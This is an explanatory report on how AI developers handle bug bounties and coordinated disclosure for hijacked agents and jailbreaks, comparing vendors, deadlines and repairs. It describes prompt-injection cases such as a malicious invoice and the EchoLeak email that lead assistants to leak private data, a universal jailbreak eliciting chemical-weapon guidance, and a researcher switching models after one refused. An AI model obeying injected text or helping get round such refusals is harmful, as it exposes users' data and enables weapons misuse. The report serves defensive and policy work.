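OpenAI divides AI findings between two bounties. Its older security bounty excludes issues with the content of a model's answers unless they have a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. OpenAI says model safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly, and asks researchers to report them through a feedback form. The newer safety bounty is less restrictive for agents. It accepts attacks in which a stranger's text makes an agent leak the user's sensitive information or take a harmful action, and other harmful behaviour by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. The covered products include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and connectors to outside services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Staff can move a report to the other bounty if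 a researcher submits it to the wrong one.

Google opened a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Reports differ on whether it covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* describes prompt injection as one of the risks the programme focuses on. Google probably pays for the consequences of a serious injection, but not for one that only changes what a model writes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google defines an AI issue as one in which interaction with a model is an integral part of the flaw. An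 attack that makes an assistant email out private records seems to qualify.

Microsoft makes the same distinction more openly. Its Copilot bounty normally excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker and attacks that only reveal the assistant's system prompt. It also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. An outsider may find that rule hard to follow, because hijacking Copilot usually involves both the model's behaviour and the permissions Microsoft gave Copilot.

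Anthropic's terms are the least clear about hijacked agents. The public bounty doesn't list prompt injection, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of models. Bypassing Claude Code's permission request plainly counts as a flaw, but some risky behaviour doesn't. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers the user responsible. Anthropic also treats flaws in preview and beta features as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably lowers the reward while few outsiders have examined them.

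| Vendor | Hijacked agents | Jailbreaks | Highest listed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if a stranger's text hijacks the agent at least half the time | Outside the public bounties; occasional private campaigns | $7,500 in the safety bounty |
| Anthropic | Not named; code flaws accepted, model content excluded | Separate email address, plus programmes for biological and cyber jailbreaks | $35,000 for a biological jailbreak |
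| Google | Accepted if the attack alters a victim's account or leaks data | Excluded; users report content through the product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Accepted if the attack harms someone other than the attacker | Content issues usually unpaid, but accepted through the research portal | $30,000 for any flaw; $8,000 for manipulating a model's answers |

### From severity to payment

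Microsoft publishes the most detailed severity ratings for prompt injection. In the 2024 version of its severity classification for AI systems, it rates an injection as "critical" if it steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on their behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, Microsoft rates the injection as "important". It treats an injection that only influences the model's output as a content issue and gives it no security rating.

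Suppose the malicious invoice worked on Copilot. The flaw would be critical if the assistant processed incoming invoices by itself, and probably important if an employee had to open the invoice first. Under the current awards, a complete report about manipulating a model's answers earns $8,000 for a critical flaw and $4,000 for an important one. If Microsoft classed the finding as information disclosure instead, the awards would be $12,000 and $6,000. A report that fits two categories receives the higher award. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much, so a report on this invoice could earn from $400 to $12,000.

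The fake marketing email described at the beginning, which makes an inbox summary omit a deadline, would have a weaker case for a security rating. The omission only changes the assistant's output, so Microsoft would probably treat it as a content issue. Marking the user's email as read is an action on the user's behalf and is more likely to get a security rating, even though the omission may harm the user more.

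Few vendors are this explicit. Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same reward scale as for other bugs, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

OpenAI reserves its top safety reward for severe, consistently reproducible issues that come with clear recommendations for fixing them. This suits the invoice case fairly well, because the researcher can recommend that a person approve outgoing email. Someone who has found a general weakness in how a model treats outside text, and knows no good fix, would find it harder to qualify.

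Google had paid a total of $890,000 for AI findings by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar. One invitation-only event in Tokyo that April drew over 70 reports and paid out more than $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The average was somewhat under $6,000 a report. The size of the event's payout suggests that invited specialists collect a large part of the money.

### The case against the present jailbreak channels

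Researchers who find jailbreaks usually have fewer options. In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave argued that these researchers often have no safe and reliable way to report their findings to developers. The two object to confidentiality agreements that never end, grading rubrics that researchers can't see, and mail that nobody answers.

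The complaint about unanswered mail comes from Barton-Cooper's own experience. xAI, now SpaceXAI, excludes model issues from its bounty and gives an email address for them. In October 2025 he used that address to report a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and the company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

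OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks concerning biological weapons, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a campaign that opened in July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got a model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical test questions. The agreement for that campaign covered every prompt, finding and communication. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants in such programmes may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty also requires confidentiality, but the company aims to authorise publication within 90 days.

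Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade attacks on their own models. Anthropic judges submissions against an internal rubric and at its sole discretion, and a developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to grade a successful jailbreak low. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full marking scheme for answers about biological weapons would reveal what a good answer contains. Their proposal mostly avoids that problem. They want a public rubric detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a submission counts as severe, and ideally an appeal to an independent expert.

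They overstate their case when they write that a researcher who isn't accepted onto a bounty has no safe way to disclose a weapons-related jailbreak to the developer. Anthropic's public bounty page gives an email address for jailbreaks, OpenAI has its feedback form, and neither company lists a confidentiality agreement as a condition for using them. OpenAI also extends its safe harbour to research on model issues that follows its rules. But neither company commits to grading reports sent through these routes, paying for them or agreeing a publication date.

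### Why vendors resist, and how well their reasons hold up

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its reward programme mainly because solving them takes long-term work across several disciplines. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds that content problems should be reported through the product itself because the feedback button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan new training.

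Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. They could also report unlawful content on a legal form, where Google says it may take no action. Neither tool let them describe the method behind the answer. Google's argument about metadata is good for a single bad answer, because the conversation contains most of what an engineer needs. But for a universal jailbreak, the engineer needs to know the technique, and one conversation may not show how widely it works.

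They also dispute that repairs must take so long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports their view, as it took only weeks to deploy a classifier against the technique that Amazon had reported. A vendor can often block a particular technique quickly, but only if it hears about it, though Google is probably right that nobody will soon eliminate jailbreaks in general.

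Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is another reason reports go unanswered, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that developers worry about liability, but it is weak evidence that the worry explains the unanswered reports, because an understaffed safety team would also fail to reply.

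A developer could adopt most of their remedies alone. A confidentiality agreement could cover harmful outputs and complete prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. It could also make exceptions for governments and other affected developers. They would also like programmes to run all year and cover more kinds of harm. In the longer term, they would have an independent clearinghouse take over grading and coordination.

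### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic already runs a programme that meets several of these demands. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, the company opened a HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic published its draft severity scale at the same time, so researchers can estimate the grade in advance.

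Anthropic runs a closed programme for biological jailbreaks. It chooses the participants and gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model running its latest safeguards. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, while the open cyber programme pays nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits this explanation, but biology also calls for more secrecy than cybersecurity. Software owners can repair a flaw once they know about it, and security researchers are used to publishing them. Nobody can patch people against a pathogen in the same way, so the questions and any accurate answers stay dangerous.

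That is a good reason to keep the questions and answers confidential indefinitely, but not to forbid a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works. It also doesn't explain why a researcher who is willing to give up the money can't publish a biological jailbreak on the same terms as a cyber one.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that argument, the open programme also has a weakness, because it offers skilled finders only credit.

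### British advice on running a programme

In September 2025, Kate S of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute published principles for programmes that collect ways to bypass AI safeguards. Their post, the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure methods apply to these bypasses. Professional Security reports that it distinguishes "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" from "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes". The post draws partly on the institute's experience of judging the Gray Swan challenge.

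Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main principles:

- The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

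Some programmes follow parts of this advice. OpenAI's 50% threshold defines success clearly, even if it is set too high, and Microsoft's conversation IDs are nearly what the third principle describes. The second principle would keep researchers from spending weeks on an attack only to have the vendor close their report as a duplicate.

The NCSC and the institute welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, but warned that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They also warned that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer should have sound basic security before starting one. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts over 140 reports about its generative AI products, about one in six of which led a product team to change something. The rate was similar across Google's other reward programmes, so AI reports do not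 seem to have wasted an unusual amount of staff time there. These figures date from before agents could write vulnerability reports in bulk.

The two bodies left several questions open, including how public such programmes should be and what incentives participants need. They also asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used. An application developer may connect the same model to a public help page or to a company's payment system, and the model's vendor may not know which.

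## How long researchers wait before publishing

After reporting the malicious invoice, the researcher has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Waiting gives the assistant's maker time to protect its customers before criminals read about the attack, and a date fixed in advance keeps the maker from taking as long as it likes. For more than a decade, the common wait for software flaws was 90 days, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced moves towards 30 days.

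### What starts and ends the clock

The disclosure window usually starts when the finder reports the flaw, but the exact start date can leave a vendor with fewer days before publication. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a window of 45 days from the initial report. When CERT/CC sends the report itself, it counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor, even if the message goes to a dead email address. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, starts earlier: its *Responsible disclosure policy* counts 60 days from the day HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or hears of it. Read literally, that policy gives a vendor that learns of the flaw three weeks later 39 days.

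A disclosure window can end on a fixed date or on one that depends on when the flaw is patched. Project Zero's 90+30 policy, in force from 2021 until November 2026, gave the vendor 90 days to produce a patch and then gave users 30 days to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Under the replacement policy, "Full 90", both become public on day 90, which leaves users 43 days to install the first patch and 7 days to install the second.

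Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why the team dropped the extra 30 days of secrecy. Attackers with AI tools can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the secrecy protected nobody. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can't keep negotiating with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

*Expanding Transparency* (2026) announces that Google will automatically publish some reports from its main reward programme, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. The policy covers reports that researchers submit on or after 1 December 2026 and that earn at least $10,000. Counting from the fix works for flaws that somebody eventually fixes, but the waiting period might never start for a weakness that nobody fully repairs.

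Most policies allow a vendor more time if it is making progress. HiddenLayer may add 30 days when a patch is nearly ready. Mindgard, another AI security company, allows extensions of up to 30 days in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, and the vendor can renew them by showing further progress. If a vendor doesn't acknowledge HiddenLayer's report within 15 days, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days instead of 60.

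Researchers wait less time before publishing when an attack is already under way, because secrecy no longer protects the victims and a warning might. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days in that case, with another seven if the software's maintainers are working on a fix and ask for more time. Google's rule is also seven days. A leak can also shorten the wait. In November 2026 the security firm Calif learned that details of a serious Java flaw it had reported were circulating, and announced that it would publish early. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon.

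Researchers can publish some details and withhold others. Calif described the Java flaw but, as Hackaday reports, has so far held back the exploits it wrote for particular applications. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. It also keeps a public ledger of flaws it hasn't revealed yet. Each entry is a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but changing the report would change the hash, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding. The researcher with the invoice could do the same to prove what they had found without showing it to anyone.

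### A repair that fails on day 35

In a hypothetical case, the assistant's maker has 90 days before the researcher publishes. The researcher reports the invoice attack on day 0, and engineers reproduce it on day 4. On day 28 the maker adds a filter that catches the invoice and announces that it has fixed the problem. On day 35 the researcher rewords the invoice, and the assistant emails out the customer records again.

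Rules that tie publication to a repair work poorly when the repair doesn't stop reworded versions of the attack. Under Project Zero's old policy, a patch on day 28 would have set publication for day 58. Unless the researcher objected, the details would have come out while a reworded attack still worked. Mindgard may treat a mitigation as incomplete, and keep the case open, if simple rewording defeats it.

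The researcher has several options on day 35.

| Option | Publication date | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the date and add the rewording to the existing report | Day 90 | The maker has 55 days left and may not finish |
| Treat the rewording as a new report with its own 90 days | Day 90 for the original, day 125 for the rewording | The account of the original may lead readers to the rewording |
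| Grant an extension in return for a definite plan | Day 104 with 14 extra days, day 120 with 30 | Other companies stay unwarned for longer |
| Publish the weakness and a workaround, but not the invoice text | Day 90, or earlier if both sides agree | Defenders can't rerun the attack, and skilled attackers can rebuild it |
| Publish early because criminals are using the attack | Day 42 under a seven-day rule | More attackers may copy it before customers react |

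If no criminals are using the attack, the best course is probably to keep the day-90 publication date and withhold both versions of the attack text. The rewording exploits the same weakness, and if every failed filter started a new clock, a maker could postpone publication indefinitely by shipping weak filters. Fifty-five days is also plenty of time for the maker to require a person's approval for outgoing email, even if fixing the model itself takes much longer. An extension is easier to defend if the maker has added that approval step and wants time to retrain the model. Mindgard's policy similarly takes retraining time into account if the vendor protects users in the meantime.

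The two sides may still disagree about whether the attack is fixed. A filter that cuts the success rate from 60% to 5% is a real improvement but not a complete repair. They could make such a dispute less likely by agreeing on day 0 how many rewordings the researcher will try and what success rate would count as a repair. Project Zero, by contrast, no longer lets the completeness of a fix affect the disclosure date, though it will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws and tell them if they haven't.

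### What the published policies promise

A policy's waiting period is hard to interpret without knowing whose flaws it covers. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the AI security company Protect AI asks outsiders who find flaws in its own systems to wait at least 90 days before publishing. HiddenLayer also asks outsiders for 90 days, but it gives other companies 60 days when it finds flaws in their systems.

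The two AI labs in the comparison have written rules for reporting ordinary software flaws that their models find in other people's code, not attacks on AI systems. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which could take longer to fix properly. Anthropic had much the same expectation but chose shorter deadlines, arguing in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. OpenAI's statement dates from June 2025, well before the surge in reports that Anthropic was responding to.

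Open-source developers also use private mailing lists to prepare fixes together. These lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days, according to Dahlman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). He treats the time given to a program's own developers separately, so the 14 days may cover only the last stage of a longer wait.

| Organisation | Flaws covered | Standard wait | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
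| Mindgard | Those it finds in others' products, with special terms for AI | 90 days in one clause, 30 in another | Renewable extensions of up to 30 days |
| HiddenLayer | Those it finds in others' products | 60 days | 30 more in special circumstances; 45 in total for silent vendors |
| Protect AI | Those outsiders find in its own systems | At least 90 days | None listed |
| CERT/CC | Those people report to it, in any vendor's product | 45 days, patched or not | Earlier for active attacks, later for changes to standards |
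| Project Zero | Those it finds in widely used software | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Seven days for active attacks; no grace period |
| Open-source security lists | Those that members are preparing to patch | 14 days at most | None that Dahlman mentions |
| Anthropic | Ordinary software flaws that Claude finds | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 if high or critical and 45 otherwise | 14 more days for progress; seven in total for active attacks |
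| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in others' software | No fixed date | May publish, for example in the public interest |

Mindgard announces a 90-day deadline but contradicts this later in the same text by saying it will publish 30 days after its first report. A vendor that hears from Mindgard should ask which deadline applies.

Neither lab's rule would help a researcher who hijacks that lab's own assistant. Anthropic's policy generally excludes reports that outsiders make to Anthropic, which fall under its disclosure and bounty rules. Those rules ask researchers to wait for written permission before publishing. From January, Anthropic will therefore normally wait 30 or 45 days before disclosing flaws in other people's software, while promising no date to researchers who find flaws in its own. A weakness in a model can take longer to repair than a coding error, which is a reason for some difference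 but doesn't explain why the wait should have no limit.

Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, whereas Project Zero gives the same time for all flaws because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find one. Project Zero is right about discovery, but a severe flaw does more damage once attackers have it, whether they discovered it or read about it. Severity is therefore a good reason for the vendor to hurry, and it justifies earlier publication only if the earlier date speeds up the repair. A practical weakness of Anthropic's rule is that the company usually defers to the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a bug "medium" gets 15 more days.

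### A simple model of waiting

The case for short windows rests on the chance that somebody else finds the flaw while the researcher is waiting. Suppose others rediscover it at a steady daily rate $r$. The chance that nobody has found it after $T$ days is $e^{-rT}$, so the chance that somebody has is

$$P(T)=1-e^{-rT}.$$

The rates below are illustrative. Nobody has measured $r$ for attacks on AI agents.

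| Daily rate | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 99% |

At a rediscovery rate of 0.01 per day, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removes more than half of the risk that someone else finds the flaw before publication. The absolute reduction in risk is smaller if the flaw is very obscure, because few people would have found it anyway, or very easy to find, because attackers will probably have it within a month.

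However, publishing gives the flaw to everyone, including attackers who had not found it. What matters to users is how long attackers know about the flaw while no repair exists. Suppose the repair arrives on day $F$. If the researcher stays silent until then, the expected number of dangerous days is

$$F-\frac{1-e^{-rF}}{r}.$$

If the researcher publishes on an earlier day $T$, attackers know by day $T$ at the latest, and the expected number rises to

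$$F-\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}.$$

With $r=0.01$ and a repair on day 60, users face about 15 dangerous days if the researcher stays silent and about 34 if the researcher publishes on day 30. But if the threat of publication leads the vendor to finish the repair by day 30, the number falls to about 4. In this model, a shorter window helps users only when it makes the vendor faster, and much of the dispute over deadlines is about whether it does.

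Project Zero's record suggests that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015 onwards. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period the team then allowed, leaving 60 that became public without a patch. The record has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and it doesn't show whether the same vendors would meet a 30-day deadline.

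The model leaves out several things. Rediscovery won't happen at a steady rate if a new AI model suddenly makes a type of flaw easy to find. Some people who rediscover a flaw will report it instead of using it, and some criminals who find it will never use it. Hackaday reports that the security company VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws catalogued in 2026. The model also omits the time users need to install a patch and the benefit of a warning that lets them switch off a dangerous feature before the repair arrives. That benefit could reverse the result for the invoice, because a company can stop its assistant from sending email on the day it reads about the attack.

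### How quickly attackers use clues

Several developers report that rediscovery has become common. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Willison quotes Willy Tarreau, who leads development of the HAProxy networking software, as saying that cases of different people finding the same bug now occur daily, which never used to happen. Anthropic has also seen more rediscovery but has published no rate. These accounts make a low value of $r$ hard to believe for bugs that AI tools can find. But $r$ can't be calculated from them, since duplicates also rise when more people send in reports of every kind.

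Attackers may need only a hint to exploit a flaw. One example from 2026 is a flaw that Sapphire Livingstone reported in cohttp, an OCaml-language library for serving web pages. An outsider could send a specially written web address and read files the site was not supposed to share. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on repairing a flaw in Cohttp, says his website began receiving probes for this kind of flaw about ten minutes after the developers shared the patch for discussion. Willison (2026), who quotes him, reports that such a discussion normally takes a few days and that releasing a fix within a week or two used to be reasonable. Madhavapeddy then used his own AI agents to show that a slight hint is enough to locate such a bug, switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused the task.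 The developers released the repaired version with a request to upgrade as soon as possible (*Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, 2026).

The ten-minute figure comes from one person's website. Automated scanners constantly try old tricks of this type on every site they can reach, so the timing could be a coincidence, and a probe isn't a successful attack. The experiment with agents is better evidence because it shows that it's possible to get from a hint to the flaw quickly, whether or not anyone did so that day.

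Even if the case happened as reported, it has little bearing on whether to wait 30 or 90 days. The danger began when the developers discussed the repair in public, and it would have begun then however long they had kept the flaw private. This suggests preparing the patch in private and releasing it as soon as other people can see it, which is hard for open-source projects because their members are used to reviewing each other's work in public.

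A flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, is a better test of the length of a window. Researchers at the company Wiz discovered it with the help of AI models on 19 August 2026, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. The PHP developers planned to release the fix nine weeks later, on 21 October. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the developers gave the public 18 hours' notice so that website owners could prepare, but someone accidentally released a video of the attack, and a security company then shipped its version of the fix six hours early.

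Dan Lorenc, who decided to ship early, says his team had heard only that something was coming in PHP. He says they found the same flaw that night by giving an AI model a basic request to look for serious bugs. *The Hackening* (Zvi, 2026) quotes his account and adds that Amazon saw attackers using the flaw by 17 October, four days before the planned release.

If the repair had been ready in 30 days, it would have come out about four weeks before the first known attack. That favours a short window, provided the developers could have finished in time. The attackers may have found the flaw on their own or heard about it as more people joined the repair work. If they heard about it, telling fewer people might have helped as much as moving faster.

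Some maintainers have considered dropping embargoes for bugs that AI finds. Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source projects, raised the idea in April 2026 because of the large number of reports and the risk of leaks. He also worried that secret flaws described in users' prompts to AI services might be revealed to other people through those services. Dahlman replied that this is probably not a main concern even with a 90-day window, since training a model takes much longer than the lists' 14-day window.

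Dahlman also objected to treating every AI-found bug alike. Almost anyone could find a flaw that a small downloadable model finds on a home computer, but a flaw that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find may stay secret for longer. In the mathematical model, $r$ depends on the cost of the search. Reporting that cost along with the flaw would give the vendor a rough idea of how much time it has.

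### Maintainers with too many reports

Software maintainers are meanwhile falling behind. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of the flaws reported.

The 12% doesn't measure how many real flaws maintainers ignore. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without a check by an outside security firm, and warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers may also reasonably decline to fix a bug in code that attackers can't reach, and many reports may be recent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November, partly because many reports turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's own findings. Still, the gap is so wide that these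 explanations are unlikely to account for most of it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) reported in May that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to his advisories in two or three days. It now takes three to four weeks, which is most of a 30-day disclosure window.

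Critics of the new deadlines cite this overload. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (2026), expects that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". When Project Zero consulted vendors, some raised the related objections that they might fix the bugs with the nearest deadlines before more dangerous ones, or might decide they could never meet the deadlines and stop trying. Silvanovich presents the gradual move from 90 days to 30 as an answer to such concerns. CERT/CC has long given a similar reason for not going below 45 days, which it already considers tough for a large organisation.

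In May, maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix a serious bug reported by Anthropic. That suggests 30 days is enough for a single bug that someone has begun to work on, although the average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unfixed. But if reports keep arriving faster than maintainers can deal with them, the wait for a fix will eventually exceed 90 days as well as 30. Overload is therefore a stronger argument for sending fewer and better reports than for waiting longer after each one. Anthropic already agrees a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and includes a suggested patch where it can. Dahlman argues that dropping embargoes wouldn't reduce the load either, because each sudden publication would interrupt people who were already busy.

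Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own schedule. When it announced the shorter windows, it was holding unpublished reports of serious flaws that had passed the existing 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. A written deadline can understate the actual wait if the finder does not enforce it.

### When no patch removes the weakness

These cases all involve ordinary code, which developers can patch, so the evidence about public clues applies only partly to weaknesses in AI models. When a vendor retrains a hosted model or changes a filter, outsiders see no patch to study, so an attacker can't do what Madhavapeddy feared. The cohttp problem applies fully to open-source agent software, whose fixes appear in a public repository. Vendors' announcements could also give attackers hints. An attacker with a capable AI model would know where to begin after reading "We have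 improved how our assistant handles invoices."

The overload figures apply even less to attacks on AI systems, because they describe open-source projects coping with thousands of separate coding errors. An AI company that receives a report about a hijacked assistant may have far more staff but take longer to fix the problem, since it might have to retrain the model. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show how long such a fix takes, and the records of particular agent attacks are a better guide. The point about queues probably does apply, because a vendor learns little from 50 reports that reword the same invoice.

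The model of rediscovery gives a clearer result. If no repair will ever arrive, publishing on day $T$ still costs something, because it hands the attack to people who would have needed longer to find it. The chance that nobody else has found it by then is $e^{-rT}$, and the average further wait would have been $1/r$ days, so the expected head start for attackers is

$$\frac{e^{-rT}}{r}.$$

If attackers would find an attack on their own at a rate of 0.01 per day, publishing on day 30 gives it to them about 74 days early on average, and waiting until day 90 reduces this to about 41 days. At a rate of 0.1 per day, publishing on day 30 gives it to them only half a day early. Waiting a long time to publish an easily found attack therefore protects hardly anyone, and the researcher may as well publish as soon as users have some way to defend themselves. Publishing an obscure attack text that works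 on many models remains harmful long after any normal deadline.

Because the exact wording of an attack is harder to rediscover than the weakness it exploits, researchers could set separate publication dates for the two. They can describe the weakness when the disclosure window closes and withhold the wording for as long as the attack works.

The window should last until the vendor has had a fair chance to limit the damage. Under its policy, Mindgard counts filters, stronger standing instructions to the model and changes to how the model retrieves data as possible remedies, and judges them by how well they hold up. In the invoice case, requiring approval for outgoing email would limit the damage more than any of these. A fixed publication date is useful even if the vendor can't repair the model, because a researcher who agreed to wait for a complete fix might never be able to warn anyone.

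## How vendors have repaired reported attacks on agents

On 3 May 2022 the AI security company Preamble privately told OpenAI that GPT-3 had the weakness researchers now call prompt injection. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, there was no quick, easy fix, and the weakness was still there months later, when other researchers found it and news of it spread on Twitter. Preamble sells protection against such attacks and is describing its own work, but the outcome it reports is believable.

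Agents give a vendor more to change. If the maker of the accounts assistant hears about the malicious invoice, it can block that invoice and others like it. It can limit the damage a hijacked assistant can do by changing the software around the model, for example to require approval for outgoing email. It can also retrain the model to ignore instructions in invoices. Vendors seldom say clearly which of these they have done, but readers can often make a good guess from the published cases.

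### Breaking one link in the attack

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new flaws in the product's ordinary software. The team first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using the flaws, but then got past those protections by hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

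OpenAI doesn't say what it changed. A day is hardly enough time to retrain and test a model, so the company probably fixed one or both of the ordinary flaws. That would stop this attack but leave the agent about as easy to hijack as before. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI retried the attack after the fix.

A vendor that judged the software flaws and the hijacking separately might have missed the danger, closing the flaws as unexploitable and the hijacking as ordinary model behaviour. CAISI had specialists in both fields on one team, early access to the product and an existing partnership with OpenAI. A stranger filling in a web form has none of these advantages, so a one-day repair is closer to a best case than a typical one.

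Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security reported in January 2025. The attacker only had to send an email. Copilot would read it and leak company information from emails, spreadsheets or chats without the user clicking anything. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it when engineers found further flaws in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said the total time was on the "very high side". The flaw was made public only after Microsoft had fixed everything, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*.

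An early, partial repair might have protected some customers for two months and, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, would have given attackers little to study. Microsoft may, however, have thought the April repair too easy to get around. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything.

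In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) reports having already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. Each system could read private data, read text from strangers, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities should stop the data theft, so a vendor can often fix the problem without changing the model. Vendors tend to block the route for sending data out, because an office assistant that can't read private data or incoming mail isn't much use.

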